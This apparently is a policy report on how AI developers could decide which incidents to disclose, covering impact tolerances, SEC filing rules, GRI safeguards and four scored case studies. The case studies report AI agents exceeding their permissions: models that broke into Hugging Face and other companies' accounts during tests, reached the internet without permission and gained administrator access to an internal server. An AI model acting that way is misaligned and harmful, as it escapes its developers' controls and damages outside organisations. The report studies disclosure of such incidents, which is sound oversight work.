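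They cite the "impact tolerances" of British financial regulation as a precedent, but the comparison is weaker than they suggest. *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) covers the tolerances that firms must set for their important services. It was published by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience* gives the regulator's definition of an impact tolerance as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured by length of time and any other relevant metrics. A bank might decide that customers can manage without a payment service for a day. That limits a single disruption but does not require the bank to notice a change in how often disruptions happen.

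Payment fraud is a closer parallel. European Union rules let payment companies skip some identity checks on low-risk online payments. A company that does so must calculate the fraudulent share of its remote payments by value over a rolling 90 days. The law sets the maximum share, so the company cannot choose a convenient one. If the company exceeds that maximum, it must tell its regulator immediately, and if it stays above the maximum for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption.

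Medical-device law comes closest to what Gomez and colleagues want. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) makes manufacturers report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious. They must do so if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable danger. If the hospital's dosing system counts as a medical device, its manufacturer may already have this duty. But the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, so it has some control over whether an increase counts as significant.

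A test of statistical significance would also be a poor choice for a popular chatbot. Suppose the expected number of users in acute distress is 500,000 a week. If users are independent of one another, chance alone will rarely move the weekly total more than about 1,400 from that number. A rise of only 0.3% would therefore be statistically significant, and the developer might have to report one every few weeks.

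A tolerance based on the size of the change would work better. The developer could report when the share of users in distress rises 20% above its average for the previous six months. It would still have to guard against two gaps:

- A slow rise could escape notice. If the share grew by 3% a month, it would stay about 11% above the six-month average and never reach 20%, but it would double in two years.
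- The number of people could grow while the share stayed the same. If ChatGPT had twice as many users and 0.07% of them were still in distress, about a million people would be affected instead of 500,000.

A fixed baseline, like the rate in the payment rules, would close the first gap, and a separate tolerance for the number of people would close the second. The developer should also publish the starting level, because otherwise readers would hear about the next increase but not the 500,000 people already in distress.

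Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions first, then monitoring continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Developers are still some way from this. OpenAI's categories of distress and Anthropic's measure of disempowerment overlap but are not the same, and both companies' figures come from one-off studies. If each developer sets its own baseline in the meantime, the baselines will not be comparable.

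### The objection to broad rules

Each of these additions would increase the number of reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements burden companies and can fail to produce useful information. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and preferred a rule focused on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

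Experience elsewhere supports the concern about volume. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with 20 harmful incidents a year could also have 6,000 near misses to report. The paper also cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

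However, rules with gaps or vague wording also cause problems. Some US states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. When US safety regulators were unclear about which documents on defects they wanted, car manufacturers denied that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same faults. This suggests that precise wording matters at least as much as a narrow scope.

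Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a non-profit that supports a national database of AI incidents, disagreed with Thierer about lawsuits. She argued that a record of reporting incidents and making improvements would help a company accused of negligence show that it acted reasonably. This is plausible if the company fixes its faults, but if it reports a fault and then does nothing, the same record could prove that it knew about the fault. Staying silent also carries legal risk, since California's complaint against OpenAI refers to incidents that the company had not made public.

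Jeanmarie's proposal is also narrower than the rules Thierer criticised. It would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses would be voluntary. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, likewise recommends a broad definition of an incident, with duties that increase with severity. Its recommendations had notable support among the experts but not consensus.

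Voluntary reporting depends on companies choosing to take part, and many may not. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses that the federal regulator had modelled on a successful one in aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so a rule that made all near-miss reporting voluntary would probably produce few reports.

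### An illustrative two-stage rule

The following rule illustrates how a developer could combine these methods with materiality analysis. No regulator or standard-setter has adopted it.

In stage 1, the developer uses materiality analysis once a year to decide in advance which classes of incident its systems could cause, such as medical errors, leaks of private data or wrongful refusals of housing. It asks affected people and experts what should score from 1 to 5 in each class, and writes down the answers. For medical errors, a 3 might mean an injury that heals without hospital treatment, a 4 an injury that needs hospital treatment, and a 5 a death or a life-threatening injury. For continuing harms, the developer publishes the current level and sets a tolerance, and harm above that tolerance counts as an incident.

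In stage 2, the developer judges each incident when it occurs. The developer discloses an incident if it appears on a short always-disclose list, or if its highest severity score is at least 4 out of 5. Before scoring an incident, the developer groups it with any others from the past six months that had the same cause.

The always-disclose list might contain four events:

- a model gives a user effective help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
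- someone copies the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
- a model gets around its developer's controls and enters a system it had no permission to use;
- an AI system disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

For everything else, the developer uses the highest of the three severity scores, unless the scale score is 1, in which case the incident scores 1. When the developer groups incidents, it scores their total harm.

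A near miss is scored for its potential harm only if people were already using the system, which limits the number of reports. A doubled dose that a nurse throws away would qualify, but one that testers find before any hospital has the system would not. Near misses with the same cause are grouped to limit the number further, so 300 of them would lead to one disclosure.

The classes help staff score incidents consistently, but an incident that fits none of them still goes through stage 2. Otherwise, the rule would not cover a new kind of harm until the next annual review. The developer should also apply the written descriptions as they stood when the incident happened, so that it cannot revise them afterwards to lower an embarrassing score from 4 to 3.

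A score of 4 under this rule differs from level 4 on the MIT scale that Gomez and colleagues used. This rule always scores a death as 5, while the MIT scale puts one death at level 3.

In the example of the two developers, suppose the leak of 3,000 patients' notes scores 4. Both developers would then disclose it, whatever else had happened that year. The small developer would no longer have to disclose its two-hour outage, and the large one would disclose four incidents instead of three.

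Setting the threshold at 4 is a judgement. Raters often disagree by a point, and a developer that wants to avoid publicity has a reason to score a borderline incident 3 rather than 4. A lower threshold would leave less room for this but would require developers to disclose more minor incidents. Before setting the threshold, a regulator could ask several developers to score all their incidents from the previous year, then compare what the public would have learned at thresholds of 3 and 4.

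## Deciding who is told, how soon, and who checks

Under the two-stage rule, a developer must disclose any incident that scores at least 4, but the score does not determine who should be told, because an incident can be material to one audience and not to another. If the hospital system doubles doses for small children, every hospital that uses it needs to know the same day, and so do the parents of any child who took one. Investors in a large developer could ignore the news. If someone copies the weights of an unreleased model, the government can investigate and rival developers can check their own security, but an ordinary user can do nothing about it.

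A developer could decide whom to tell by asking what each group could do with the information. It will often need to disclose the same incident several times, with different contents and on different days. Partnership on AI, for example, expects safety researchers to rely on incident reports but make little use of SEC filings.

### What each channel gives and exposes

| Channel | What people harmed by the incident get | What it may expose |
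|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to an authority | Help, if the authority acts | Personal data and security details, if the report leaks |
| Sharing among developers | Nothing directly, though other companies may fix the same fault | Trade secrets, to competitors |
| Public notice | A warning, and grounds for seeking a remedy | Details that help attackers, and sometimes victims' identities |
| Securities filing | A public record, written for investors | Weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed |
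| Annual report | An account of patterns, months later | Little, because the company has time to remove details |

A confidential report can contain the most detail. A developer could give an agency the exact prompt that made its model help with a chemical weapon, but it could never publish that prompt. The agency, however, needs staff who can act on the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. An agency that receives a report about the tenant-screening tool but doesn't act on it does not help the refused applicants.

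Developers also share information with one another. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to do so, and they have tried it out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws that someone could exploit, such as ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
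- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which gives some protection to trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe them. The agreement's narrow scope keeps the exchange useful to specialists, but would probably exclude a tool that confuses tenants who share a name.

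The Forum wants developers to handle most near misses through voluntary sharing, and it doesn't want sharing to trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable when the near miss is an odd result that nobody yet understands. But under this approach, six competitors could know about a serious danger that no authority had heard of. A law could avoid both problems by making the duty to report depend only on the event, so that sharing information would neither create the duty nor satisfy it.

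A public notice helps third parties the most but also poses the greatest security risk, which the developer can reduce by publishing in stages. On the first day it could name the product, describe the harm and tell users what to do, then add the technical cause once it had fixed the fault. If it withholds something permanently, it could say so and explain why. GRI requires the same of a company whose report omits mandatory information about how it manages a material topic, for instance because the information is confidential.

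People may not be able to tell from a public notice whether an incident affected them. A refused tenant who reads that "a matching error affected some rental applications" cannot know whether theirs was one of them. So a developer may also need to contact affected people privately, or have its customers do so. Similarly, European data protection law normally requires a company to tell people directly if a leak of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk.

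### Four business days, counted from a judgement

An annual materiality cycle is much too slow for disclosing individual incidents. If an incident happens in January and the company's sustainability report comes out the following April, readers learn about it 15 months later. An annual report is still a good place for totals and trends, including continuing harms such as user distress.

Securities law has a faster procedure for single events. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a public company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it to be material. The company reports it on Form 8-K, which US companies use for important news between regular reports. It judges materiality from a reasonable investor's viewpoint, as in the TSC case.

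The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no specific number of days. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on a Monday, decides three weeks later that it is material, and files that Friday. It has met the four-day deadline even though it filed 25 days after the discovery. California's deadline for critical safety incidents runs from discovery instead.

The later start makes sense because a developer that hears of one doubled dose may need a week to find out whether its system or a nurse made the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that deadlines lead to unreliable reports when they assume the company has already found the root cause. To avoid this, an AI rule could require the developer at first to report only what happened and whom it might affect, within a fixed time of discovery, and to explain the cause later.

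### What experience with the cybersecurity rule has shown

People who have studied the rule disagree about whether it works. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), that it seems to have worked. They say that companies now disclose cyber incidents much faster and in a more comparable form, and that the SEC's enforcement helped.

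In *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 292,984 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by event. They found 309 that reported cybersecurity incidents, but only 48 of these used Item 1.05, the SEC rule's dedicated heading. Some of the others came before the rule took effect in December 2023. Since then, about two thirds of cybersecurity incident filings have used other headings, mostly Item 8.01, a voluntary category called "Other Events".

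The labels contain errors, and the collection may be missing some filings. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, had already counted 54 filings under Item 1.05 by November 2025. Even so, an investor who searched only under that item would clearly miss most of the incidents that companies disclose.

This does not show that companies are breaking the rule, because Item 8.01 is the proper place for an incident that isn't material. The confusion seems to have begun with overreporting. According to SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade associations, some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they had finished judging materiality, or while stating that they expected no material effect. In May 2024, an SEC official reminded companies that Item 1.05 was for material incidents only. Filings under it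 fell by more than half in 2025, while companies made about 50 under Item 8.01.

The Supreme Court worried about this kind of defensive disclosure in the TSC case. An AI rule would therefore need a separate, clearly labelled place for voluntary reports from the start.

SIFMA also argues that the rule helps criminals. Some attackers have threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless they paid a ransom. Publicity can alert other attackers to a weakness before the company has fixed it. A company may delay its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. However, the associations consider that process too narrow and complicated for the first days of an attack.

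The associations represent companies that want the SEC to repeal the rule, so they had a strong incentive to look for its faults. Their security argument also applies to only some AI incidents. It is a good reason to delay publishing a method for getting around a model's safeguards. But the doubled dose involves no attacker, so a warning on the first day could only help hospitals.

### The proposal for an AI item

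Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to model an AI disclosure rule on its cybersecurity rule. Form 8-K would get a new item for material AI incidents, and annual reports would get a standing section on how the company uses and oversees AI. A model change or failure would require a filing only if it had "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results".

Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that requires a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They also suggest warning signs that should lead a company's lawyers to consider a filing, such as a statistically significant change in how often a model produces harmful output. Statistical significance is a poor trigger for public reports but would do less harm as a trigger for an internal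 review.

To show the need for the item, the researchers collected 7,856 filings on Form 8-K that mentioned AI, from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned business matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety rarely came up. Of the filings a language model could read, it rated two thirds as positive in tone. Companies seem to use the form mainly to announce good news about AI. This fits Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that companies rarely report specific AI incidents.

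The new item would still use a financial test. It would probably cover the dosing fault if the developer had to compensate hospitals. The tenants the screening tool wrongly rejected are not the developer's customers, so the item might not cover that error unless they sued or a regulator stepped in. The item would also require a filing about a lost supplier, which may matter to investors but has little to do with safety.

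The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, does not want a separate disclosure item for AI. On 4 December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee voted for a more modest step, which would require companies to define AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of it (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Atkins rejected the idea the same day (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes his view that "investors can rely on our current principles-based rules".

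In a speech the following March, Atkins warned against making each new technology "a pretext for new line items", because a mass of information can hide what matters (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). Morrison (2026) reported in *SEC Chair Atkins Highlights Financial Materiality and Rule 14a-8 Reform* that Atkins still wanted to return company disclosures to financial materiality in July. Under this approach, a company must still disclose an AI incident that is material to investors, but the incident gets no special heading or deadline.

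The concern about volume is stronger for annual descriptions than for incidents. SIFMA observes that companies now describe their cybersecurity management in very similar terms, so investors learn little from these descriptions. Incident filings are far too rare to overwhelm readers. Dolphin and colleagues found 48 under Item 1.05 among nearly 293,000 filings.

The SEC may cut back its cybersecurity rule. Atkins has asked for comments on reforming the SEC's disclosure requirements, and the trade associations responded by calling for that rule's repeal. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not change the annual cybersecurity requirement.

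### More developers are becoming public companies

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote their brief, so neither an AI item on Form 8-K nor the form's existing rules would have applied to them. The researchers blamed a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private, and wanted Congress to reverse it. The problem has begun to shrink without action by Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX went public in June 2026, that Anthropic filed for a listing on the Nasdaq in October, and that OpenAI's listing was expected in 2027.

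Anthropic's filing includes an unusually long list of risks, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It tells investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Despite the list's length, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

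A warning about possible incidents is also different from a report of actual ones. Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to report events that are material to its investors on Form 8-K. A near miss that alarmed safety researchers but cost the company nothing would probably not qualify.

### Reasons to keep quiet

In every channel except a mandatory report with a fixed trigger, the developer judges its own incident, and it has several reasons to judge it leniently. One is that disclosure may lower its share price. Block found that share prices fell by an average of 3.1% between the day before a company filed under Item 1.05 and five trading days afterwards. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5%, while larger companies gained 0.4%. The sample is small and the figures are not adjusted for market-wide movements, but they suggest that small developers have more to fear from investors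 than the largest ones do.

Large developers may worry more about lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of US class actions accusing companies of misleading investors about AI. There were 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024, and another 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. SIFMA warns that if a company hurries out an early disclosure that turns out to be wrong, plaintiffs may use it against the company and insurers may use it to refuse a claim.

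Staying silent is risky for the developer too, because someone else may reveal the incident. That risk is highest when the victim is a company with its own security team, like Hugging Face, and lowest when the victims don't know that an AI system was involved. Those victims are also the people consultation misses, so the developer has the strongest reason to stay silent about harm to them.

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how developers behave when publication is voluntary. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. All three did so after Hugging Face made its break-in public on 16 July.

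The companies may have searched their records because of OpenAI's case and reported what they found, or they may have already known about their incidents and found it easier to disclose them once a competitor had taken most of the criticism. Outsiders could tell which was true if developers had to state in every notice the dates on which they discovered, assessed and disclosed the incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a voluntary account can be frank. In it, the company judged that its own models had behaved recklessly. But Anthropic chose the evidence and drew the conclusions itself, and the four incidents it assessed do not include another that UK government testers reported.

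### GRI's safeguards

GRI reporting has the same conflict of interest, since a company that follows the standards decides which of its own harms are material. GRI has four main safeguards against abuse, and the table shows how each might work if a developer applied it to incidents.

| Safeguard | Status under GRI | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented threshold | Recommended | A developer that raises its threshold after an embarrassing incident | A threshold that was too high from the start |
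| Board approval | Recommended | Managers who hide bad news from directors | Directors who also prefer silence |
| Explanation of omitted sector topics | Required | A whole class of harm that the developer ignores | A single incident within a class it does report |
| External assurance | Recommended | Scores that the evidence does not support | Incidents that nobody recorded |

The only safeguard GRI requires is that a company explain why it left out any topic listed in the standard for its sector. An oil company has to explain why it left out land rights, for example, but the requirement has no effect on AI developers because GRI has no sector standard for AI. Until GRI writes one, a regulator or an industry body could publish a list of likely harms and ask developers to account for each.

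Board approval would need to work differently for incidents, because a list of what the company will report does not show directors what it left out. They would learn more from a monthly list of incidents that scored 3, just below the threshold, and could ask why, for example, a leak of medical notes had not scored 4.

External assurance, in which an outside firm checks a company's work, could be the strongest check. GRI wants companies to seek it for the process by which they choose material topics, and wants that process to be replicable. For incidents, that means a second team with the same evidence should reach about the same score. An assurer could test this by rescoring a random sample of the incidents that the developer did not disclose. Suppose 200 incidents scored 3 in a year, and the assurer rescores 40 of them and finds that 6 should have scored 4. That is 15% of the sample, which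 suggests that the developer wrongly withheld about 30 incidents. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 55, but even the lower figure would be worth publishing.

The developer could also publish how many incidents received each score, without describing the incidents. Many scores of 3 and very few of 4 would suggest that staff were rounding down.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and courts

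A legislature can compel developers to hire an assurer, which GRI cannot do. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. How much they reveal about incidents will depend on whether auditors can read the developer's logs and internal reports, or only its policies. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, the auditors will have a reason not to upset them.

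An audit takes place after the event, so it cannot warn a hospital in time. But it can make developers more careful, because staff who score an incident will know that an outsider may later review the score. Some evidence suggests that official pressure changes what companies report. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of annual reports, cites research showing that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued new guidance.

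Auditors can only examine what the company has recorded. An employee may know about an incident that a manager kept out of the records, or about the argument that lowered a score from 4 to 3. SB 53 protects only some of these employees, so an engineer who worked on the hospital system and reported one child's overdose would probably have to rely on other whistleblower laws. A developer could fill part of this gap by letting any employee send an incident directly to the board or the assurer for a second score.

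Courts can punish a developer that conceals harm or lies about it, and they can force it to hand over internal documents. In May 2025, for example, a US court allowed a case to proceed against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot had allegedly encouraged. The family could sue because they had found the messages. The refused tenants have no such messages, so a lawsuit on their behalf would probably have to wait until an auditor, an employee or an agency revealed the fault.

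## Four incidents taken through the procedure

Three real incidents and one hypothetical show how the steps fit together. The real ones are the break-in at Hugging Face, signs of acute distress among ChatGPT users, and the search changes that hurt Turkish news outlets. In the hypothetical, a developer finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before release. The scores and ratings of concern are illustrative, and no developer, regulator or standard-setter has adopted them.

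The developer applies impact materiality to each incident and checks the law. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but none of the incident-reporting laws covered earlier would require a developer to publish an account of any of the four incidents.

For scope, 1 means one person or organisation, 2 up to 100, 3 up to 10,000, 4 up to a million, and 5 more than a million. The score is based on the number who suffered the main harm, and the developer scores any other harm separately. If the evidence supports a range of scores, the table shows the highest.

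| Case | Scale | Scope | Irremediable character | Highest score | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Has happened |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Continuing |
| Turkish news outlets | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Has happened |
| Flaw fixed before release (invented) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Nearly certain before the fix, low after it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

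The scale is 3 because the agents took login credentials and some private data but, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The company could rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, so most of the harm was easy to undo. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy.

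The scope score would have risen during the investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an attack on one outside company, which would score 1. A week later, it added that its models had entered four accounts on four publicly available services. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) confirmed that the agents had also exploited code run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. These additions raise the score to 2. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its models entered during other tests. Under the two-stage rule, it would group these with the break-in if they had the same cause.

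OpenAI could consult Hugging Face, Modal and the owners of the accounts only once it knew that its own agents were responsible. By the time it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. OpenAI would have had to go through Hugging Face to consult people who store private data there, and on 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the agents had accessed customers' data.

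The highest score is 3, which is below the threshold of 4. OpenAI would still have to disclose the break-in, because events of this kind are on the always-disclose list.

The list might have required an earlier notice if it covers a developer's own systems. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal servers on 26 June, about two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. But somebody would have had to recognise what had happened. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, yet the leaders who handled an outage of the server in July did not know how significant that behaviour was.

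### Acute distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues describe that figure as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15%. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive for a figure of 800 million weekly users. That would mean about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second, with some people in both.

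These numbers are uncertain because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch most real cases. Suppose only 0.03% of users had symptoms of psychosis or mania. A detection system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else would also flag about 0.07% of users, and more than half of the people it flagged would not have the symptoms. But 0.03% of users is 240,000 people, so the scope score would be 4 either way.

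It is harder to tell how much of the distress ChatGPT causes or worsens. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsuitable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not give the rate itself for real use, so outsiders cannot estimate how many people received a response that might have hurt them. The score for scale might be 3 if ChatGPT mostly prolongs distress people already had, or 5 if it contributed to any of the reported deaths. The table uses 5, and a death also scores 5 for irremediable character.

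OpenAI cannot reasonably ask someone in the middle of a psychotic episode to rate their concern about ChatGPT. Contacting everyone its system had flagged would also alarm many people who were well. OpenAI could instead consult people who have recovered, and their families. It could also ask some of the more than 170 clinicians who helped it improve ChatGPT's responses to act as proxies. But OpenAI chose these clinicians, and their agreement on whether responses were desirable was only 71% to 77%.

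Under the two-stage rule, OpenAI would publish the current level of distress and set a tolerance. To reach a tolerance of 20%, the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania would have to rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, or by about 112,000 people. A change in how OpenAI detects distress could produce the same rise, and it warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. OpenAI could guard against this by running the old and new methods side by side before replacing the baseline.

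### The search changes in Turkey

The main harm here is the income that independent outlets lost when Google sent them fewer readers. Estimates of the drop in readers differ, partly because they measure different things. According to Bianet's *Turkey's independent media protest Google over ‘algorithmic censorship'*, nine outlets said many sites had lost 98% of their referrals from two Google services, Discover and News. Allmendinger and colleagues put the fall in traffic at 60–80%. Both figures could be right. If the two services had supplied 70% of a site's visits, losing 98% of those would cut its total traffic by about 69%.

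A loss of that size threatens a newsroom's survival, but the sites stayed online and nobody was physically hurt, so the scale is 3. Someone who gave more weight to press freedom might score it 4. The scope is also 3, because the loss affected the outlets and their staff, probably hundreds of people.

The decision then depends on how hard the harm is to undo. The first drop in traffic lasted only about a month, which suggests that lost readers can return and would support a 2 or 3. But Gazete Duvar closed in March 2025, and a closed newsroom is hard to rebuild, which would support a 4.

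The closure counts only if Google's changes contributed to it. The outlet also blamed inflation, but according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, its owner said the closure was due to financial difficulties caused largely by the algorithm rather than by politics.

Google could check the claim by estimating what the site would have earned with its earlier traffic. Until then, it would use the score of 4, and the case would just reach the threshold. If the estimate showed that Gazete Duvar would have closed anyway, the score would fall to 3 and Google would not have to disclose anything.

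Readers suffered a separate harm. If Google decided that each reader had lost almost nothing, it would score the scale as 1 and that harm would not count. If it scored the scale as 2 and the outlets had more than a million readers between them, the resulting scope score of 5 would be enough to require disclosure. So the result could also depend on how much Google thinks independent news is worth to a reader.

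The outlets were easy to identify, but in their open letter in Duvar English they complained that they had been unable to start a continuing dialogue with Google. The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, was also available as a proxy, and in its statement *Turkey* it urged Google to reverse the changes immediately. Readers who no longer saw the outlets' articles in their feeds would be harder to consult, because many would not have noticed that the articles were missing.

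### A flaw fixed before release

Suppose a developer is about to release an app that reads photographs of blood sugar meters and tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. In tests on 20,000 photographs, the app misses the decimal point three times. It reads a normal 5.8 as 58 and recommends a large dose to someone who needs none, which could kill them. The developer fixes the fault, and the app makes no such mistakes on another 20,000 photographs.

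The developer had expected 200,000 people to each take four photographs a day. At the original error rate, the app would have made about 120 dangerous recommendations a day. Many users would have noticed the mistake, but some would probably have died, so scale and irremediable character both score 5. Scope scores 3, on the assumption that between 100 and 10,000 people would have followed the advice.

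The likelihood depends on when the developer scores it. On the day of discovery, harm was nearly certain if the app went on sale unchanged. The fix made harm much less likely, but the second round of tests provides only limited evidence of this. With no failures in 20,000 photographs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 20,000, which was the rate before the fix. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need to test about 3 million photographs with no failures.

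Some companies multiply severity by likelihood, including the luxury clothing maker Moncler (*Materiality matrix*, 2025). If the developer did the same, the flaw, with a severity of 5, would score 25 before the fix (likelihood 5) and 5 after it (likelihood 1). The score after the fix is lower than the 8 for refund errors in the earlier example. GRI's standard requires severity to come first, which would prevent the flaw from ranking below refund errors.

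People who already take insulin could represent the app's future users. A diabetes charity could too, if the developer confidentially told it about the flaw.

Under the two-stage rule, the developer doesn't have to disclose the flaw, because nobody was using the app. This exclusion avoids penalising developers for thorough testing. If 50 patients had already tried the app in a pilot study, the rule would have required disclosure of the same flaw. Other developers' apps might also miss decimal points, so the developer could still warn competitors and any regulator of medical apps without publishing a notice.

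### Comparing three tests

The first test in the comparison requires disclosure when the mean concern among the groups the developer consults is 3.5 or above. The table gives the invented ratings.

| Case | Ratings of concern from 1 to 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's business customers 2, its employees 4, Hugging Face 5, outside researchers 5 | 4.0 |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | Business customers 2, users in general 2, employees 3, clinicians 5 | 3.0 |
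| Turkish news outlets | Advertisers 2, search users 2, the outlets 5, press freedom groups 5 | 3.5 |
| Flaw fixed before release | Pharmacies that plan to sell the app 2, employees 2, a diabetes charity 4 | 2.7 |

The next table compares this test with financial materiality and the two-stage rule. It treats every developer as a listed company for the financial test.

| Case | Mean concern | Financial materiality | Two-stage rule |
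|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Disclose | Probably disclose | Disclose (on the list) |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | Don't disclose | Unclear | Publish the current level |
| Turkish news outlets | Disclose | Don't disclose | Disclose (score of 4) |
| Flaw fixed before release | Don't disclose | Don't disclose | Don't disclose |

The tests all require disclosure of the break-in, but they could have required it at different times. Investors had a reason to care because OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs and was later sued by California. On 20 July, outside researchers did not yet know of OpenAI's role. If OpenAI had consulted only its customers and employees that day, their mean concern would have been 3.0 and the company would not have disclosed the incident. The two-stage rule would have required disclosure as soon as OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

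In the distress incident, the concern test disagrees with the two-stage rule because most of the people it counts are well. Even if OpenAI could include users in acute distress, and they answered 5, the mean would rise only to 3.4. The financial result is unclear because lawsuits or new rules could be expensive for a company that depends on a chatbot. Investors might still hear little about the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave the risks of overreliance on their chatbots and of unsafe use largely undisclosed.

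In the Turkish case, the financial test differs from the other two because the outlets bore the loss. The mean concern is exactly 3.5, and it reaches the line only because the outlets take part. If Google left them out, the mean would be 3.0 and Google would not disclose the incident. Google could realistically leave them out, given their complaint about the lack of dialogue.

The insulin flaw has the highest possible severity score, but no test requires the developer to disclose it. The people consulted know that the developer has fixed it, investors have lost nothing, and the two-stage rule excludes products that nobody is using. To make such flaws public, a regulator would have to remove that exclusion.

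### Moving every score by one point

A developer should check whether a small scoring error would change its decisions. The table shows each case with all three severity scores lowered by one, then raised by one, up to a maximum of 5.

| Case | Highest score | If all scores fall by one | If all scores rise by one | Does the two-stage decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 3 | 2 | 4 | No |
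| Distress among ChatGPT users | 5 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Turkish news outlets | 4 | 3 | 5 | Yes, Google would not disclose at 3 |
| Flaw fixed before release | 5 | 4 | 5 | No |

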